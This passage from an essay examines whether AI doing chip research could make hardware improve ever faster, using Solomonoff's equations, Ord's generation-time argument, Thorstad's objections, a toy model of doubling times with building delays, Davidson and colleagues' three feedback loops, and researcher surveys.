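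Tasks with checkable answers offer a way past that limit. A model can attempt thousands of mathematics or programming problems, and software can identify which attempts succeeded. The model then learns from those attempts, even if no person could have written them. A faster machine can generate and check more attempts, so better hardware does produce more training data here. Chan and colleagues credit this method with much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming. They expect it to work well for AI research too, since agents can quickly test whether a change improves a model.

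Patel and Han are less sure how widely it will work. People may struggle to demonstrate tasks to a system that is better than they are, and in fields such as biology, feedback from the real world is often slow, expensive or unreliable. They did not test synthetic data, and they warn that if it helps only a little, the main source of progress in pretraining will stall.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a stronger objection, that AI would need millions of examples of people doing every kind of job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow an acceleration in AI progress but probably not stop it. This conclusion applies to AI systems that also improve their own software. If the learning method stayed fixed, developers could not switch to one that needed fewer examples. In fields without quick,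 reliable feedback, AI would then improve only as fast as people could collect results.

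## Could AI systems make the hardware itself improve faster?

Bostrom's argument takes the pace of hardware progress as given, with people designing the chips that the AI runs on. But an AI that can do the work of a capable person could also do chip research, and each new generation of chips would then speed up the AIs designing the next one.

### Doublings that come sooner and sooner

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) worked out this idea 13 years before Bostrom's paper. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and that progress was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, costs would halve every two years instead. He wrote this as two equations:

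dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The variable c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers. Solomonoff chose the constant A so that x doubles every four years if the community stays the same size. In the first equation, money adds researchers faster when computing is cheap, and in the second, more researchers make computing cheaper.

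Together, the equations imply that the community becomes infinitely large in a finite time, however little anyone spends. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. Solomonoff calculated that the community would then become infinite in 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it would take 11.1 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5 years. He didn't believe this would happen, and took the infinity as a sign that the equations would stop working before then. But he thought the community could grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years of the middle case.

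Yudkowsky made a similar argument in an essay of 1996. Its opening lines, which Papworth (2005) quotes in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, restate Moore's law. Computing speed doubles every two years, then every two years of work, and finally every two "subjective" years, meaning years as the researchers experience them. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds up the times for AI researchers whose speed doubles with each new generation of chips:

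2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the total never exceeds four years, even for an unlimited number of doublings.

The speedup doesn't have to be this steep for the total time to stay finite. Ord recounts that Hans Moravec, whose estimate of the brain's computing power Bostrom used, found it would be enough for the nth generation of machines to be n² times as fast as the first. The generations would then take 2 years, 2/4 of a year, 2/9 of a year and so on, for a total of about 3.3 years. If the nth generation were only n times as fast, the total would grow without limit.

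The philosopher David Chalmers discussed this argument in 2010 as the "speed explosion". He distinguished it from an intelligence explosion, in which each AI designs a more intelligent successor, because either could happen without the other. The series above produces only speed. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, quotes Chalmers' description of a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. More speed would not close that gap, as with Vinge's dog.

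### Each doubling takes more research

Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. For example, American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one per billion in the 2000s.

Chips show the same pattern. Thorstad cites Bloom and colleagues (2020), who found that research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because companies put far more people and money into research. AI systems doing this research might be better than humans at keeping track of a large body of knowledge, but Thorstad argues that the remaining problems would be harder for them too.

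The series would still converge despite the eighteen-fold decline, because the decline was spread over many doublings. At one doubling every two years, the 43 years contain 21.5 doublings. Since 18^(1/21.5) is 1.14, each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the one before. An AI workforce that doubles in speed each time would more than make up for that. Its second doubling would take 1.14 years instead of one, its third about eight months instead of six, and the whole series would take about 4.7 years. The series would fail to converge only if each doubling needed at least twice as much research as the last.

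Thorstad is right that even a slow decline in productivity becomes large over many cycles. But he is arguing against claims that AI will improve by many orders of magnitude. He accepts that falling productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, and three to five doublings may be a small enough advance to qualify.

Yudkowsky later doubted another step in the argument, that faster computers would help human engineers improve chips much faster. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he expected chips to double every 19 months instead of every 18 if Intel's engineers had much slower computers on their desks, and every 17 months if they had much faster ones. Computing speed was not what limited their work. An AI engineer would benefit far more from a faster computer because it would think faster, but it would still have to wait for someone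 to make the chips.

### A toy model with building time

The next table divides the two years between doublings into research, which AIs can speed up, and building, which they can't. This toy model is meant to show which assumptions matter, not to predict dates. AIs do all the chip research from the start, and the first doubling still takes two years. In all but the first two rows, each later doubling needs 14 percent more research than the one before. The AIs move to new chips as soon as the chips are ready, and their software never changes. The model leaves out physical limits and the cost of research.

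In every row except the first and last, doubling the computing power doubles the AIs' thinking speed. The last row uses Erdil's cube-root rule, so doubling the computing power makes them think only 1.26 times as fast.

| Assumptions | 3 doublings | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | Unlimited doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People keep up the two-year pace | 6 years | 10 years | 20 years | Never |
| Original series | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 years |
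| 14% more research each time | 3.8 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.7 years |
| The same, with 3 months of building | 4.1 | 5.1 | 6.6 | Never |
| The same, with 1 year of building | 4.9 | 7.2 | 12.3 | Never |
| Cube-root rule, no building time | 5.5 | 8.3 | 13.5 | 21.7 years |

Building time matters much more than falling research productivity. If each cycle includes a year of building, doublings can't come more than once a year, even as research time shrinks towards zero. Ten doublings then take about 12 years, compared with less than five without the building time.

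For the first three doublings, AI researchers make less difference than the original series suggests. They save two and a half years out of six, or about one year in the version with a year of building. The first doubling takes two years in every row because the AIs do that research at their original speed. Most of the acceleration therefore comes after the few generations that Bostrom had in mind.

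The last row is probably too pessimistic, because extra computing power that can't speed up one AI can still run more copies of it. In an afterthought to his paper, Solomonoff suggested that a machine with n times the capacity would be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could share ideas in full detail, while scientists have to put theirs into words. The model also assumes that research stops while a factory builds the previous design. A real company could meanwhile work on the next chip, though its AIs would still be running on older hardware.

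### How long building takes

How long improved hardware takes to build depends on what the researchers change. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that factories can start printing a new chip design within weeks. Fitting a new manufacturing technique into existing factories takes months, and building a new chip factory takes years.

Manufacturing enough chips takes time too. NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips had recently doubled about every 12 months, so Davidson and colleagues estimate it would take about a year to produce as many new chips as already exist. A company that only wanted to upgrade the AI systems that do its chip research would need a small fraction of those chips and could get them sooner.

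More basic changes are much slower. The most advanced chips depend on EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print very fine circuits. Ord cites designing a successor to EUV as an example of a cycle that takes decades. One year of building is therefore a fair guess for replacing most chips with a better design, but far too short for progress that needs new factories or a new way of printing circuits.

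AI has so far automated only parts of this work. Chan and colleagues cite the example of AlphaChip, a Google DeepMind system that arranges the components on a chip. Layout is one step in chip design, and speeding it up doesn't make factories any faster to build. Chan and colleagues also point out that better chips have long powered better chip-design tools, but AI systems could do a much larger share of the work in this feedback loop.

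### Why the time around the loop matters

Ord calls the time needed to go once around a feedback loop its generation time. If the generation time can never fall below some minimum, AIs can complete only a finite number of loops before any given date. Each loop adds a finite improvement, so the total improvement by that date is finite, no matter how large the individual improvements become.

Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and the improvements add up without limit. Ord uses two extreme cases to show how much depends on the generation times. If the nth loop takes 1/n of a year, growth never reaches infinity at a finite date, even with astronomically large improvements. If the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, which is only slightly less, growth does reach infinity at a finite date,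 even if the nth loop adds only 1/n to the AI's ability.

Models that treat progress as continuous can leave out this limit. Thorstad describes one from Bostrom's 2014 book in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. Going from a thousand times to infinity would take about three days, which is too little time to train a large model, let alone manufacture a new chip.

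Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He expects progress to speed up while AIs take over the research and the loops get shorter. Once the loops reach their minimum time, progress might settle into fast exponential growth, which would eventually level off. The toy model in which building takes a year also speeds up until its doublings come about once a year, but it has no upper limit on computing power.

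He also warns that most of these models describe growth in computational efficiency rather than intelligence. Ord thinks today's designs might stop improving on tasks without checkable answers, even with unlimited computing power. If so, endless hardware progress would not guarantee a system better than people at everything.

### Software, chip design and factories

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. In the software loop, AIs improve algorithms, training data and other parts of AI development that need no new hardware. In the chip-technology loop, AIs do the kind of research done at companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC (which manufactures chips) and ASML (which makes EUV machines). In the chip-production loop, robots build and run chip factories, and even mine the raw materials.

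A loop accelerates if doubling the research or labour put into it more than doubles its output. The table gives the group's rough estimates for each loop on its own. The last column shows how much effective computing could grow before reaching physical limits.

| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12 times |
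| Chip technology | Months to adapt factories, many more to print chips | 65% | 10^6 times |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10^5 times, using energy captured on Earth |

These chances are three people's judgements and leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. The analysis behind them is in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), which calls itself a rough research note.

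The figure for chip production is high because twice as many robots can build twice as many new robots and factories. Any improvement in the robots would then make output more than double. Scarce raw materials could reduce output, but Davidson and colleagues note that innovation has more than made up for past shortages.

For chip technology, Davidson and colleagues report that each doubling of research inputs has historically brought about five doublings of computing per dollar. Thorstad's figure implies nearly the same return, since transistor density doubled 21.5 times while research increased eighteen-fold, or 4.2 doublings. But these research inputs include spending on laboratories and equipment as well as researchers. AIs that supplied only the thinking would therefore gain less computing from each doubling of their effort, though Davidson and colleagues still expect a gain of more than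 one doubling.

Software research has brought much smaller returns than hardware research. One estimate is 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of cognitive work, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Hardware research thus seems to offer more progress for the same effort, but software improvements come into use much sooner.

The three loops could also strengthen each other. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research in several sectors at once, with progress in one sector helping the others and a richer economy paying for more research. In their simple simulation, full automation of software research and only 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. Hardware research could therefore contribute long before AIs did most of it. But by Ord's argument, growth can keep accelerating like this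 only until some necessary step, such as building a factory, can't go any faster.

Rising costs could also slow the process down. Sebastian Benthall argued in 2017 that an AI can improve only so much by changing its own program. After that, it needs more hardware and data, which become increasingly expensive to acquire. Ord notes that sustaining Moore's law has required growing amounts of capital. The hardware loops can keep accelerating only if AI produces enough income or savings in production to cover these rising costs.

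### Why software would probably come first

Chan and colleagues focus on software because AI systems are quickly getting better at AI research and because developers can use an improved system almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. They report figures from Anthropic showing that its AI systems wrote a few percent of its approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026.

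Chip research is harder to automate. Davidson and colleagues explain that specialists outside AI companies pass much of the expertise on to one another, so there is less material to train AI on. The tasks are also more varied, and engineers need physical experiments to test ideas. Automating chip production would also require advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

Chan and colleagues calculate how fast a fully automated software loop might run. They start from Ho and colleagues' estimate of software progress, which doubles the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. Using the average research returns that Ho and Whitfill found, each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before:

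4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months for nine doublings

In the toy model, hardware doubling times shrink faster, with each doubling taking 57 percent as long as the one before if there is no building time. But the first doubling takes two years, so the software loop could complete nine doublings before the hardware loop completes one.

The software estimate is uncertain. In two of the three areas of AI research that Ho and Whitfill studied, the range of plausible returns includes values at which progress would slow down instead. Software research also needs computing power for experiments. If those experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. AI researchers would then have to wait for better chips or more of them, and the slower hardware loops would determine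 how fast AI improves.

Davidson and colleagues consider several ways the loops could interact. In their gradual scenario, software and chip research are not enough to accelerate progress, so it speeds up only as robots expand chip production over a long period. In their rapid scenario, a large burst of software progress comes first and produces technology that shortens the delays in making chips. Hardware could then improve much faster than in the toy model, but mainly because software had already improved.

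The accelerating series therefore adds little support to the claim that hardware alone would be enough. It requires human-level AIs to design better chips while nobody uses them to improve their own programs, even though that work would probably produce gains sooner.

### What AI researchers expect

Surveys have asked AI researchers how soon vastly superhuman AI would follow human-level AI. In results that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024, the median answer was a 10 percent chance within two years and 60 percent within thirty. Thorstad cites a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues in which the median chance of superintelligence within two years was also 10 percent. Preliminary results from a 2022 survey were similar.

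Three to five doublings would take six to ten years, which falls between the two periods in the 2024 results, so the survey gives no direct estimate for "a few generations". The answers are compatible with a slow transition, but they also leave a substantial chance that thirty years, or fifteen doublings, would not be enough.

The question also let respondents count better algorithms, retraining and AI-designed successors, so the probability they would give for faster chips alone should be no higher and is probably lower. Many researchers in the 2016 survey took the possibility of AI-driven improvement seriously, and more than half gave a weakened version of the intelligence explosion argument more than a 40 percent chance of being correct.
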